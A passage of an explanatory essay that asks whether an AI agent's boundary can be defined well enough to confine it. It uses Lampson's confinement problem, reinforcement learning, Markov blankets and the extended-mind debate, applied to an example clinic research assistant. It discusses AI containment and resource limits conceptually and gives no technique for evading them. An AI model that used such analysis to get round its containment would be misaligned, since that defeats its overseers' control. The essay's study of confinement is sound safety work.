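# Can an artificial agent's boundary be specified well enough to confine it?

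## What it would take to confine an artificial agent

Confining an AI system means stopping it from affecting the outside world or passing information to it except through permitted channels. The idea comes from computer security, where Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program without the program passing the customer's data to the program's owner. Writers on AI safety call the same problem "boxing" or "containment". *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, an essay by Andrew Critch on the forum LessWrong, lists it among eight open problems that Critch thinks would benefit from a better account of where a system's boundary lies.

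A confinement rule needs a boundary between the system and the rest of the world, a list of what may cross it, and a way to enforce the list. Take the rule "the assistant may send text to the user's screen and nothing else". The list is short, and a firewall might enforce it. The words "the assistant" set the boundary, but they are easy to overlook. If they leave out part of the system, the firewall can work perfectly while the rule fails, because the traffic that matters runs through the omitted part. Lampson could start from a ready-made unit, a program called by another program. Present-day AI agents (systems that take in information and select actions toward some goal) seldom consist of a single unit.

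An agent's boundary can also be used to restrict its resources. Confinement concerns what a system can affect, whereas resource restriction limits what an agent may hold or use, such as computing power, money, access to other systems, and influence over people. A confined agent could still use a million hours of processor time without leaking any information, and an agent on a strict budget could still send a disastrous email. Confinement requires a boundary to determine which events count as crossings, while a resource limit requires one to determine whose consumption counts toward the limit. For example, a limit of ten processor-hours is ambiguous until someone specifies whether a helper program's hours count.

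### The example system

Consider an AI research assistant with five parts:

- a language model that runs on a server
- a notes file, which the model writes and later rereads
- a search tool, which takes a query and returns web pages
- a second copy of the model, which the first one calls for subtasks
- a person, who reads the assistant's advice and carries it out

Suppose a clinic needs a refrigerator for vaccines. The model searches for candidates, hands one long technical manual to the second copy, and saves the findings to the notes file. The next morning, the model retains nothing from the earlier session, so it rereads the file, finishes the comparison, and recommends a purchase, and the person places the order.

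Commercial systems look much like this. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's description of its Research feature, in which one agent plans the work and then creates others to search in parallel. The system also has a memory module for combining results, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

Recent technical papers disagree about which of the five parts belong to the agent, mostly without debating the question. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, defines an agent as a model's parameters plus a "scaffold" of prompts, memory, external tools and control logic. Its reason is that the model alone keeps no state between calls, so it needs something persistent around it to act autonomously. This definition puts the notes file and the search tool inside the agent. But *From Pixels to Digital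 Agents* (2026), a study of the environments in which researchers train agents, counts an external tool's response as part of the environment. The two definitions are compatible if the boundary runs through the search tool, with the means of calling it inside and the pages it returns outside.

The notes file is no easier. Developers mostly build memory into the agent's own program, and *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues that they should make it a separate layer, in part so that organisations can audit it and users can inspect or delete what it holds. Someone could accept this argument about good management and still think of the file as the agent's memory. The formal model in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes the memory store in the state of the scaffold, but an item in the store is not active until the system retrieves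 it into the context, the text the model is working from at that moment. On that account, a remark about the clinic's budget could be in the assistant's memory all week but active for only a few seconds.

The agent might also include a person. According to an older edition of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, an advice-giving computer and the human who gives it information and carries out the task may together be one agent. In the 2023 edition's *Agents Situated in Environments*, humans instead mediate an advising system's perceptions and actions, so the clinic's buyer looks more like a channel than a component. The same passage counts teams of robots and societies as agents, so the two copies of the model could also count as one agent.

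These choices change what a rule forbids. If patients' details must not leave the agent, the model may write a patient's name in the notes file only if the file is part of the agent. Under a limit of ten processor-hours per agent, the assistant gets twenty if the second copy counts as a separate agent. And if the person is part of the agent, then the order and the payment are also the agent's actions, and no firewall around the server will stop them. It is disputed whether a complete wiring diagram of the five parts would settle where the agent's boundary lies.

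### The loop that takes the line as given

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, has a standard picture of an agent in its surroundings. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set it out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives a description of the environment's state, $S_t$, and selects an action, $A_t$. One step later it receives a number, the reward $R_{t+1}$, and finds itself in a new state, $S_{t+1}$. Then the cycle repeats:

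$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, \dots$$

The environment is everything outside the agent, and a single function describes it completely: $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, the probability of landing in state $s'$ with reward $r$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. This requires the state to contain everything about the past that affects the future, a condition called the Markov property. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the same loop and adds that in real systems the agent often cannot observe the full state and may need memory to compensate. For the clinic's assistant, the state might be the model's input text, the action a message or a search query, and the reward a score for good advice.

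Sutton and Barto's rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore outside the agent, and so are an animal's muscles. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge, since an agent may know exactly how its environment works and still be unable to change it at will. Sutton and Barto always place the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the agent's task. Yet *SIA* (2026), which describes a system that improves its own code and weights, lists the grader, the code that computes the reward, as a component of the agent. Both placements are reasonable for their purposes, but they would lead to very different confinement rules.

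The rule gives mixed results on the example system. The model can write any text to the notes file, which suggests that the file is inside the boundary, but only as long as no other program can edit it. The search results and the person are outside. The model controls what it sends to the second copy but not what comes back. Read strictly, the rule even puts the model's own trained parameters outside, since the running assistant can't alter them.

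Sutton and Barto write that the boundary can sit in different places for different purposes, so they do not present the rule as fixing one correct line. In practice, they say, one determines the boundary by selecting the states, actions and rewards of interest. In one of their exercises, on driving a car, the actions could be movements of the pedals and wheel, the torque of the tyres on the road, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. Someone must choose among these before the loop can start, and Sutton and Barto ask the student whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one or whether the choice is free.

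The mathematics of the loop also doesn't show which side is the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a function from the history of signals to probabilities over actions, and an environment as a function from that history to probabilities over observations. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The definitions therefore allow us to describe the search tool as an agent whose actions are web pages and the language model as its environment, though that would be a silly description.

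Moving the boundary can also leave a system's behaviour unchanged. Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) considers a step that processes raw input before a learning program uses it, and that can be counted as part of either the agent or the environment. The choice generally changes $Q^*$, the function that gives the best total reward achievable after each action in each state, but many learning algorithms run identically either way. Having the source code may not be enough to locate the boundary either. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) points out that it is not always clear which parts of a program are the "agent", especially when the program is one long series of instructions.

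### Independence, blankets and bits

Another approach tries to define the agent's boundary statistically. Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds once the third is known.

This example uses three yes-or-no variables from the clinic and, for the moment, places the notes file inside the agent. The inside variable is whether the notes favour buying a certain refrigerator, the blanket variable is whether the message on the screen recommends it, and the outside variable is whether the person buys it. Suppose the notes are favourable half the time, the message matches the notes nine times in ten, and the person decides based on the message alone, following it eight times in ten. The person then buys 74 percent of the time when the notes are favourable and 26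 percent when they are not, so the notes and the purchase are related. When the message is "yes", the notes are favourable with probability 0.9 and the person buys with probability 0.8. Both happen with probability 0.72, which is exactly 0.9 × 0.8, so once the message is known, reading the notes does not improve a guess about the purchase.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that does this for a whole system. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, give the condition, which in words is:

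$$p(\text{inside}, \text{outside} \mid \text{blanket}) = p(\text{inside} \mid \text{blanket})\; p(\text{outside} \mid \text{blanket})$$

The message is no longer a blanket if the person also sees the notes file. In this example, the person now buys nine times in ten when notes and message are both favourable, one time in ten when both are unfavourable, and half the time when they conflict. With the message fixed at "yes", favourable notes and a purchase occur together with probability 0.81, but the product of their separate probabilities is about 0.77, so the two are not independent. Information has leaked from the inside to the outside by a route other than the designated one.

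The condition is of limited use for finding agents. It is symmetric, so swapping "inside" and "outside" leaves it unchanged, much as with the reinforcement learning loop. Beck and Ramstead caution that a blanket indicates only a possible division of a system into two interacting parts.

One also cannot get a blanket by adding variables until the equation holds. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) shows why with the example of a burglar alarm that can be set off by either movement in the house or a surge in the electricity supply. Movement and surges are independent, but once you know that the alarm rang, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely. Observing the alarm makes the two dependent, so any blanket around "movement" that includes the alarm must also include the surges.

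Mutual information turns the yes-or-no test into a quantity. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. If the clinic's message always matched the notes, it would carry 1 bit about them. At nine matches in ten, it carries 0.53 bits. This is well short of 0.9 because the reader cannot tell which messages are wrong. LibreTexts' *Symmetric Binary Channel* explains that errors destroy information by leaving an observer at the output uncertain of the input. Conditional mutual information measures how much knowing one variable still reduces uncertainty about another after a third is known, and it is zero exactly when the blanket condition holds. In the case where the person sees the notes, it is about 0.06 bits per message, which a designer might decide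 to accept.

### Seven views of the line

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, hold that function decides what belongs to a mind, and on their reasoning a notes file that functions as memory is part of the agent. Their critics reply that an AI model can depend on a file at every step without the file becoming part of it. Some proponents of the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how things persist amid their surroundings, think an agent's Markov blanket is a real boundary that exists whether or not anybody models it. Bruineberg and colleagues object that the blanket is a tool for statistical inference and part of the statistical model, so it marks no physical edge without further philosophical premises. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* treats a boundary as a limit on information flow, which can hold more or less well. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*,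 argue that the boundary is part of a frame, the set of choices an observer makes before calling anything an agent, and that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries. An engineer who follows Lampson can try to avoid the question, because confinement is a constraint imposed on a running program, and a perimeter that designers draw and enforce might hold regardless of where the agent really ends.

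## The view that function decides what is part of an agent

Clark and Chalmers begin their case with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit gaps. A player can imagine the shape turned or press a button to turn it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a quarter turn by button takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while imagining the same turn takes about 1,000. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not just to put it in position. In those cases, pressing the button serves the same purpose as imagining the turn and takes about a third of the time.

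Now suppose the player has a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers expect us to count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. But the button performs the same kind of computation, and excluding it because it is outside the skull would beg the question. Under their general rule, the parity principle, a part of the world is part of the cognitive process when it functions as a process that we would readily call cognitive if it went on in the head.

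### Otto and Inga

Someone could accept this about processing and still hold that beliefs are only in the brain. So Clark and Chalmers describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks there too. We would normally say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think we should also say that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook.

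Clark and Chalmers reject the obvious alternative, that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, because it adds a pointless step to every explanation of what Otto does. It would be just as pointless to explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto inside the skin but whose notebook wrongly gives 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, and the only current difference between him and Otto that explains this is in the notebook.

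Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

- Constant use: Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its information would be relevant.
- Easy access: he can get at the information without difficulty.
- Automatic endorsement: he accepts what he reads there without checking it.
- Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

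They regard the first three conditions as crucial and leave the fourth open, since a person might acquire beliefs subliminally or through memory tampering. None of the conditions has to be met perfectly. Otto can't consult his notebook in the shower, but Inga can't consult her memory while she sleeps, and a surgeon could interfere with her brain.

The argument depends on functionalism. Wheeler (2010), in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism*, gives the usual definition: what makes something a mental state of a certain type is how it functions, not what it consists of. With that made explicit, the argument runs as follows:

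1. Whether a state is a belief depends on the role it plays in guiding thought and action.
2. Inga's stored memory of the address is a belief, even while she is not thinking about it.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the same role for Otto, in every respect that matters to belief.
4. Being inside or outside the skin is not itself part of that role.
5. So the entry is one of Otto's beliefs, and part of Otto's mind is in the notebook.

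Without the first step, the third shows only that a notebook can resemble a memory. A philosopher who thinks that beliefs must consist of neural activity could accept the resemblance and still reject the conclusion. The third step also has its own difficulty, because someone has to decide which similarities matter. Otto's entries don't fade or blend into one another as memories do, and he has to look at them. Clark and Chalmers call such differences shallow. But a detailed enough description of memory's role would exclude Otto's notebook, and a loose enough one would include almost anything.

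### How much the argument lets in

Critics worry that the mind will come to include every reference book and website a person could consult. Clark and Chalmers reply that a resource must meet their conditions to count. The internet probably fails several of them for most people, although some files on a person's own computer might pass. Clark and Chalmers accept a few surprising cases, such as a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals, or a spouse who remembers names for both partners. They also accept that, in intermediate cases, whether a belief is present may have no definite answer or may depend on the standards used.

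The philosopher Mark Sprevak argues that a functionalist can't stop at Otto's notebook. Much of functionalism's appeal comes from the thought that a Martian with no neurons could still have beliefs. To allow for this, a functionalist must describe mental roles coarsely and leave out whatever is peculiar to human brains. But for any condition on Otto's notebook, we can imagine a Martian whose inner memory fails to meet it. A Martian might, for instance, hatch with a library of facts in its head and never consult most of them. If that library is part of the Martian's mind, then by parity a shelf of unread encyclopedias is part of its owner's. The conditions were meant to exclude the encyclopedias, but a functionalist who accepts this Martian can't justify them. Sprevak finds this result so implausible that he counts it against functionalism itself. A functionalist could avoid it by describing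 the roles more narrowly, but that would exclude Otto's notebook too, so Clark and Chalmers's moderate position fails either way.

*Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* replies that a functionalist can hold that all mental states are functional and still define human belief by its particular links to consciousness and deliberate judgement. Martians would have their own family of connected states. A notebook's records might then lack the right links to the rest of a human's mind, and they have no links at all to a Martian's. This reply keeps bookshelves from counting as part of the mind by casting doubt on whether Otto's notebook counts, so it helps functionalism more than it helps Clark and Chalmers.

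Wadham, in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, objects to the argument on different grounds and also criticises Sprevak's version. Wadham argues that the common-sense functionalism Clark relies on does not imply an extended mind. Clark also needs an assumption about the nature of mental kinds, one that common-sense functionalists deny. Clark and Chalmers had already conceded that ordinary usage might not credit Otto with a belief. They argued that we ought to use the word "belief" more widely because the wider notion explains more. That claim is weaker than saying we have discovered a fact about Otto, and the difference matters to anyone who hopes to determine an agent's boundary from the facts alone.

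Richard Menary and John Sutton avoid much of this by dropping the demand that outer parts resemble inner ones. On their approach, called complementarity, a notebook is useful because it differs from a brain. Its entries stay as written, and their owner can reorder them or give them to somebody else. Menary and Sutton focus on how well the brain and the notebook work together. Clark and Chalmers partly anticipated this idea in 1998, when they described language as a complement to our inner states and said that children's brains develop to fit the tools around them. Sprevak's argument about Martians has less force here, since it depends on comparing an outer process with an inner one.

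The design of AI agents fits complementarity rather well. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that a shopping list does not enlarge anyone's biological memory. It describes developers doing something similar for language models, moving memory, skills and rules of interaction into outside structures so that the model doesn't have to work everything out again each time. But complementarity lacks a test as simple as parity's. Almost every useful tool complements its user, so we still need to know how much integration is enough. The extended mind entry at Knowledge (XXG), a Wikipedia mirror, adds that this version may be a claim about what helps cognitive science explain behaviour rather than about what a mind is. A boundary that is useful for explaining an agent's behaviour might be a poor one for confining it.

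### When the thinker is a program

It is easy to confuse two questions about AI and the extended mind. The first is whether an AI system can become part of a person's mind, as Otto's notebook did. The second is whether files and tools can become part of an AI system. In the clinic's case, the first question is whether the assistant software has become part of the buyer's mind, and the second is whether the notes file has become part of the model.

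Most philosophical work on this view concerns people. Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), which starts from the premise that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems out of biological and other resources. Noller goes further in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* (2025) and argues that language models are components of extended human agency and should be governed as such, not as autonomous moral subjects.

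The condition of automatic endorsement causes a problem when the resource is a language model. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), automatic endorsement is the main way in which teams of people and AI systems fail. A person who uses a language model well will therefore check its answers, and under the original conditions that makes the model something the person consults, not part of their mind. The assistant would become part of the clinic buyer's mind only if the buyer ordered whatever it recommended. In *Rethinking human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, Oliveira (2025) argues that the conditions tacitly assume the human continues to decide whether an outside resource should keep its role. Unlike a notebook, an AI system might interfere with that decision, so Oliveira adds a condition, maintainability, which requires that the person remain able to evaluate the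 system and to keep or end the connection.

The parity principle needs some repair before it can be applied to AI systems. Under the principle, we decide whether a process is part of the mind by considering what we would say if it went on in the head. Clark and Chalmers did not think the mind ended at the skull, but they could assume everyone agreed that what is inside it counts. A program has no such agreed interior. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likens the context window to working memory, the trained weights to long-term knowledge, and added storage to a notebook. It also notes that a capacity the model lacks on its own may appear once developers add the surrounding software.

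Herbert Simon suggested that even a person's own memory is an outside resource, which the real inner processes search. Clark and Chalmers thought most people would find that this shrinks the mind too much. But Simon's view is close to an ordinary engineering description of a language model. If the agent is only the computation that produces the next word, its context window is already an outside resource, like a notebook. But if the agent is everything running on the server, even the notes file may have been inside all along. The parity principle can extend an agent only after someone has decided what the agent includes to begin with.

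Pellegrino and Garasic (2020), in *Artificial intelligences as extended minds. Why not?*, argue that a cognitive system needs no biological part. Their "extended parity" thesis is that a cognitive system made of a human brain and its environment does not differ substantially from one made entirely of AI systems and their environment. They rely on Clark's reply to Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who object that coupling a thing to a thinker does not make it part of the thinker. Clark replies that a part of a cognitive system need not be cognitive itself. Pellegrino and Garasic want to show that artificial agents could in principle bear moral responsibility, and their conclusion is conditional on accepting the extended mind. They need only some system of machine and surroundings to have a mind, but a designer who wants to confine that system also needs to know how much of the surroundings it includes.

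In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) examined a real system they had built, named Digital Andy. They put 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words, in a database and connected it to a version of GPT-3.5. When a user asks a question, an application finds the passages closest to it in meaning and pastes them into the model's prompt. When asked "Who is Otto?" without the database and with ordinary instructions, the model remarked on the Germanic origins of the name, but with the database it identified the man with the notebook.

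The model also got Otto right without the database when the researchers merely told it to impersonate Clark. Some of Clark's philosophy must already have been in its weights, so perhaps the database was redundant. Smart and colleagues don't think redundancy matters in itself. Someone who could multiply 777 by 999 mentally may still do it on paper, and the paper is then as much part of the process as it would be for anyone else. It would matter if the model ignored the retrieved passages. Their evidence that it used them is an informal comparison of answers to 20 questions.

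Smart and colleagues found a more serious problem in who decides to look things up. Otto decides to look up the address, but Digital Andy never makes such a decision. The application receives the question, searches the database, calls the model and collects its answer, so one could just as well say that the application has extended itself with a language model. Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy is probably not an extended system, although they do not all agree on how much weight this problem deserves. The objection does not apply to models that call their own search tools, as nearly all current agents do, but it still applies to parts of those agents. For example, if the clinic's software loads the notes file every morning before the model starts, the model, like Digital Andy, has not decided to look anything up.

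### The conditions applied to the clinic's assistant

To apply the conditions, we have to choose a core. We choose the running language model, with its weights and current context, and assume that its own output determines when it opens the notes file, searches the web or calls the second copy.

The notes file meets the condition of constant use if the model rereads it before making any recommendation that depends on it. Merely having the file isn't enough. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) gave agents a fast memory store and found that they wrote up to 17 items to it during a task but read from it only once, seeing at most eight. In the basic version of the setup, every fact the agents failed to recall was in the store. Khan and Lipizzi contrast this with a guard program that checks the store before every action, whether or not the model is inclined to. *The Library Theorem*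 (2026) similarly treats a model with an indexed file system as a different cognitive system, rather than a model with a tool, but only if the model consults the index instead of answering from its weights.

The assistant constantly uses the search tool too, but not any particular web page. It may read a supplier's page only once, which is more like Otto glancing at a guidebook than consulting his notebook.

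**Easy access.** Khan and Lipizzi turn this condition into a limit on delay. Let $r$ be the time the model takes for one step of reasoning, $c$ the time for one lookup, and $\beta$ the largest share of total time that memory may take up. The number of lookups the agent can afford per step is then

$$f_{\max} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{r}{c}$$

If an agent takes one-second steps and spends a tenth of each step on memory, it can make about 950 lookups per step in a store inside its own process. With a cloud store and a network service to prepare each query, it can make only 0.36 lookups per step, so it can't check its memory at every step. In an experiment that fixed the time available for memory and varied only the store's speed, agents took no redundant actions with the fast store and an average of 7.2 out of 12 when each lookup took 110 milliseconds longer.

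That is good evidence that speed changes what an agent does, but weaker evidence about where the agent ends. Clark and Chalmers describe a woman, Lucy, whose brain has only a slow connection to her own memory, and they have no doubt that she believes what she remembers. Khan and Lipizzi acknowledge that Otto's notebook is too slow for working memory and class it as long-term memory instead. A networked notes file that the assistant reads once each morning could also be long-term memory. On this reading, the delay affects what kind of memory the file is, and excludes it from the agent only if the model often has to act without it.

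Whether material meets the condition of **automatic endorsement** depends on how the model treats what it reads. If the model relies on yesterday's note that a refrigerator holds 5°C without checking it, the note functions as a memory. If its instructions tell it to verify every note against the manufacturer's page, the note is more like a tip from a colleague. Search results should fail this condition, because a careful assistant compares sources. An assistant that accepts the first page it finds would satisfy it, and so would come closer to having the web as part of its mind. This is awkward for confinement because the less a model scrutinises outside material, the stronger the case for calling that material part of the agent, yet unscrutinised material is what a designer should worry about.

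**Past endorsement.** The fourth condition, which Clark and Chalmers left open, requires that information be present because the agent once accepted it. This would stop web pages from counting as part of the gullible assistant. The notes in the file would pass only if the earlier session of the model that wrote them counts as the same agent. If the clinic's supplier replaced the model overnight, the new one would inherit notes that it had never endorsed. If an intruder added a line to the file, the fourth condition would keep it out of the agent's memory, while the first three would let it in. A designer who adopts this view therefore has a practical reason to keep the condition that philosophers find most doubtful.

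The second copy of the model is more like the Tetris button than a notebook because it carries out a process. It reads a long manual, and we would call that reading part of the model's thinking if the first copy did it. If the first copy acts on the summary without opening the manual, then by parity the second copy is part of the agent, and its processor time would count toward the agent's ten hours. The case is weaker if the first copy checks the summary line by line.

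The buyer, who places the order, mostly falls outside the agent, but the conditions do little to establish this because Clark and Chalmers wrote them for beliefs, and the buyer mainly acts. The buyer could still serve as a memory. If the model always asks the buyer for the budget and never questions the answer, the buyer plays roughly the same role for the model as the waiter does for his regular customer.

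With the model as the core, and ordinary careful use, the boundary then includes the notes file and often the second copy, and excludes the web and most of what the person does. But the boundary can move. Suppose the clinic's supplier gives the model a context window large enough for a month's work, and the model gradually stops opening the notes file. The server, the permissions and the file haven't changed, but the file no longer guides what the assistant does, so by the first condition it is no longer part of the agent. A patient's name that the model wrote there in the first week would have been inside the agent then and would be outside it now, though nobody moved it. To enforce a rule against patients' details leaving the agent, somebody would have to monitor which files the model reads as well as its network traffic.

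## The view that causal contact is not membership

Someone could accept everything Clark and Chalmers report about how heavily Otto relies on his notebook and still deny that the notebook is part of his mind. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa make the objection with a joke in which Clark is asked why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answers that it was coupled to the mathematician. Coupling is reliable two-way causal interaction, and Adams and Aizawa don't deny that people are coupled to their tools. They object that defenders of the extended mind treat being coupled to a thinker as enough to make something part of the thinker. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy, where constitution is the relation between a system and its parts.

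The inference from causal contact to membership fails in ordinary biology. The neurons leading to a muscle make it contract, but they aren't part of the muscle, and the release of neurotransmitter at the junction isn't part of the contraction. Adams and Aizawa also imagine a person who always carries a rock, uses it a lot and trusts it implicitly. They say that, by Clark's reasoning, the rock would be part of that person's memory.

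The muscle example shows that even tight coupling doesn't make one thing part of another. The rock example is less convincing because the rock holds no information for anyone to trust. Neither example shows that the notebook is outside Otto's mind, because Clark and Chalmers argued from the notebook's role in guiding what Otto does, not from his interaction with it alone. Other writers have been less careful. In *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited*, Aizawa (2010) argues that even the simplest coupling arguments are more common than advocates of extended cognition realise, although most people agree that they are fallacious.

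### What would make something part of a mind

Adams and Aizawa think that if coupling doesn't determine whether a thing is part of a mind, the thing's own nature must. That requires a "mark of the cognitive", a feature that distinguishes cognitive processes from all others. They proposed one with two conditions in *The bounds of cognition* (2001).

One condition is that a cognitive process must involve non-derived content, which is meaning that doesn't come from a convention. The word "dog", a stop sign and a fuel gauge mean what they do because people settled on a use for them. According to Adams and Aizawa, thoughts don't get their meaning this way, because people can only set up a convention for something they can pick out. A community can agree that a yellow flag means surrender, but it can't do the same with a pattern of neural firing, since nobody knows which pattern to choose. Otto's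 notebook contains only written English, so on its own it fails the condition.

Clark's counterexample is a person who solves a logic problem by picturing overlapping circles. The person is certainly thinking, but the meaning of the overlap is a matter of convention. Adams and Aizawa reply that the convention is only part of the image's history. Nobody had mental images of cars before there were cars, but that doesn't make the meaning of such an image conventional.

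The other condition concerns how the process works. Psychologists have found regularities in human memory and perception. Under Weber's law, for example, the smallest change a person can notice in a stimulus grows in proportion to the size of the stimulus. DVD players, cameras and phones also process information, but they do it differently from brains and from one another. A science of brains plus tools would have to cover an open-ended assortment of devices. Adams and Aizawa present this as what current evidence supports, so they can allow that a mind might one day extend into a device of the right kind.

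Kaplan (2012) objects in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition* that nobody has a satisfactory account of non-derived content, and quotes Adams and Aizawa's own admission that it is unclear which objects have it. Facchin argues in *Why can't we say what cognition is* that cognitive science can't currently identify any mark of the cognitive. These arguments hurt Adams and Aizawa's positive proposal much more than their objection, since we can know that a nerve isn't part of a muscle without a complete theory of muscles.

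Robert Rupert, another critic of the extended mind, starts from the whole system instead of asking which states are cognitive. He defines a cognitive system as a persisting, integrated set of mechanisms that work together, in varying combinations, to produce a wide range of intelligent behaviour. A person's eyesight, memory and grasp of language work together in task after task. A pencil joins them only for a particular sum, so it is something the system uses rather than part of it. Integration comes in degrees, and one can estimate it from how likely a mechanism is to contribute to a task given that the others do. Otto is a hard case for this view, since his notebook persists and helps with most of what he does.

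Rupert also argues that external memory differs from biological memory in its details. People who have memorised one set of word pairs find it harder to learn new partners for the same words, whereas writing a new list in a notebook is as easy as writing the first. Clark and Wheeler reply that only a more abstract similarity matters. Kaplan points out that neither side has an independent reason for its preferred level of detail.

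### Whether the charge lands

Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, offers a parallel to the pencil joke. Suppose someone asks why a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex thought it saw a spiral, and is told that the neuron was coupled to the monkey. This is also absurd, because single neurons don't think, but the neuron is still part of a monkey that does. So the fact that pencils can't think doesn't show that they can't be part of something that does. Clark says the appeal to coupling was never meant to make an object cognitive by itself. The conditions on Otto's notebook were meant to identify the kind of coupling that makes something a working part of a larger system.

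Clark adds that his critics must also appeal to coupling. Even if we had a theory of exactly which things are fit to be parts of minds, we would still have to look at what each is coupled to in order to say whose mind it belongs to. He is willing to grant that a cognitive system must have some non-derived content, but he denies that every part must have it. A moral agent may need to be able to reason about the good of others, but nobody requires this of each part of the agent.

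Richard Menary objects to the assumption behind the charge, that a tool is attached to an already complete thinker. In his view, Otto's handling of the notebook and the processes in his brain together make up the remembering, so the notebook isn't coupled to an act of remembering that was already under way. This avoids the fallacy, although a critic can still ask why the handling should count as part of the remembering rather than one of its causes. In *The value of cognitivism in thinking about extended cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2010) defended their position against both Clark and Menary.

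A more radical response is to deny that the distinction matters. Ross and Ladyman (2012), in *The alleged coupling-constitution fallacy and the mature sciences*, argue that mature sciences don't rely on a sharp division between what a system is coupled to and what constitutes it. Physicists and economists choose variables and work out how they depend on one another, without deciding which are really inside the system. If Ross and Ladyman are right, the extended mind's defenders have ignored a line that the best sciences don't draw. But neuroscientists do seem to draw it. The visual system stops working without oxygen from the lungs, yet people who study object recognition don't list the lungs among the visual system's parts.

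### Changing the part and changing the whole

Kaplan wants to turn that practice into a test. The test can't rely on how strongly two things are coupled. A toaster depends completely on electric current, but the generator that supplies it isn't part of the toaster. This example counts against Herbert Simon's suggestion that a system's boundary falls where interactions among the things inside are stronger than their interactions with things outside. Strong correlation can also mislead. Blood flow follows brain activity closely enough for scanners to rely on it, yet few neuroscientists think the change in blood flow helps to perform the cognitive task.

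The test Kaplan adopts comes from the philosopher Carl Craver and goes by the name mutual manipulability. Let $\psi$ stand for what the whole system is doing and $\varphi$ for the state of some candidate part. The candidate is a real component if two kinds of experiment succeed:

- Bottom-up: intervening on $\varphi$ changes $\psi$.
- Top-down: intervening on $\psi$ changes $\varphi$.

Neuroscientists already combine the two. In 1968 a team vibrated the skin of monkeys and found neurons in the brain's touch area that fired in time with the vibration. Thirty years later, another team trained monkeys to compare the frequencies of two vibrations, then replaced one vibration with electrical stimulation of those neurons, and the monkeys did just as well. Together the experiments are good evidence that the neurons are part of the mechanism for telling frequencies apart.

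Kaplan then applies the test to things outside the brain. People's reaching movements change when gravity is twice or half its normal strength, but reaching for a cup does not change gravity, so gravity is a background condition. A gecko's grip similarly depends on the surface it climbs, but gripping does not change the surface. Some of the water around a bluefin tuna does pass the test. The tuna swims about seven times faster than its muscles alone should allow, partly by making small vortices with its tail and exploiting them. Altering those vortices would change the tuna's swimming, and its swimming changes the vortices, so they are part of its propulsion mechanism, unlike the wake of a passing ship.

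Kaplan provisionally judges that Otto's notebook also passes the test. A wrong address in it would send Otto to the wrong street, and we would expect him to rewrite some of his notes when he does a task that demands memory. But the result depends on Otto rewriting his notes. If he only looks up the museum, the notebook doesn't change, and it resembles the gecko's wall.

Kaplan also says that the test gives only a sufficient condition, so failing it doesn't prove that something isn't a component. This seems inconsistent with his using it to exclude gravity and the wall. Baumgartner and Wilutzky, in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, think he has misread Craver, who treats failure as evidence that something isn't a component. They add that a test that could only include things would be biased in favour of the extended mind.

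### When one intervention changes both

Baumgartner and Wilutzky's main objection is more damaging, and it applies to the experiments themselves. Their example is a study in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen. People kept glancing back at the pattern instead of memorising each block's colour and position together. When the experimenters made them keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, the task took about three times as long. Kaplan thinks a defender of extended cognition can claim the eye movements as a component, because doing the task changes them and preventing them changes how the task goes.

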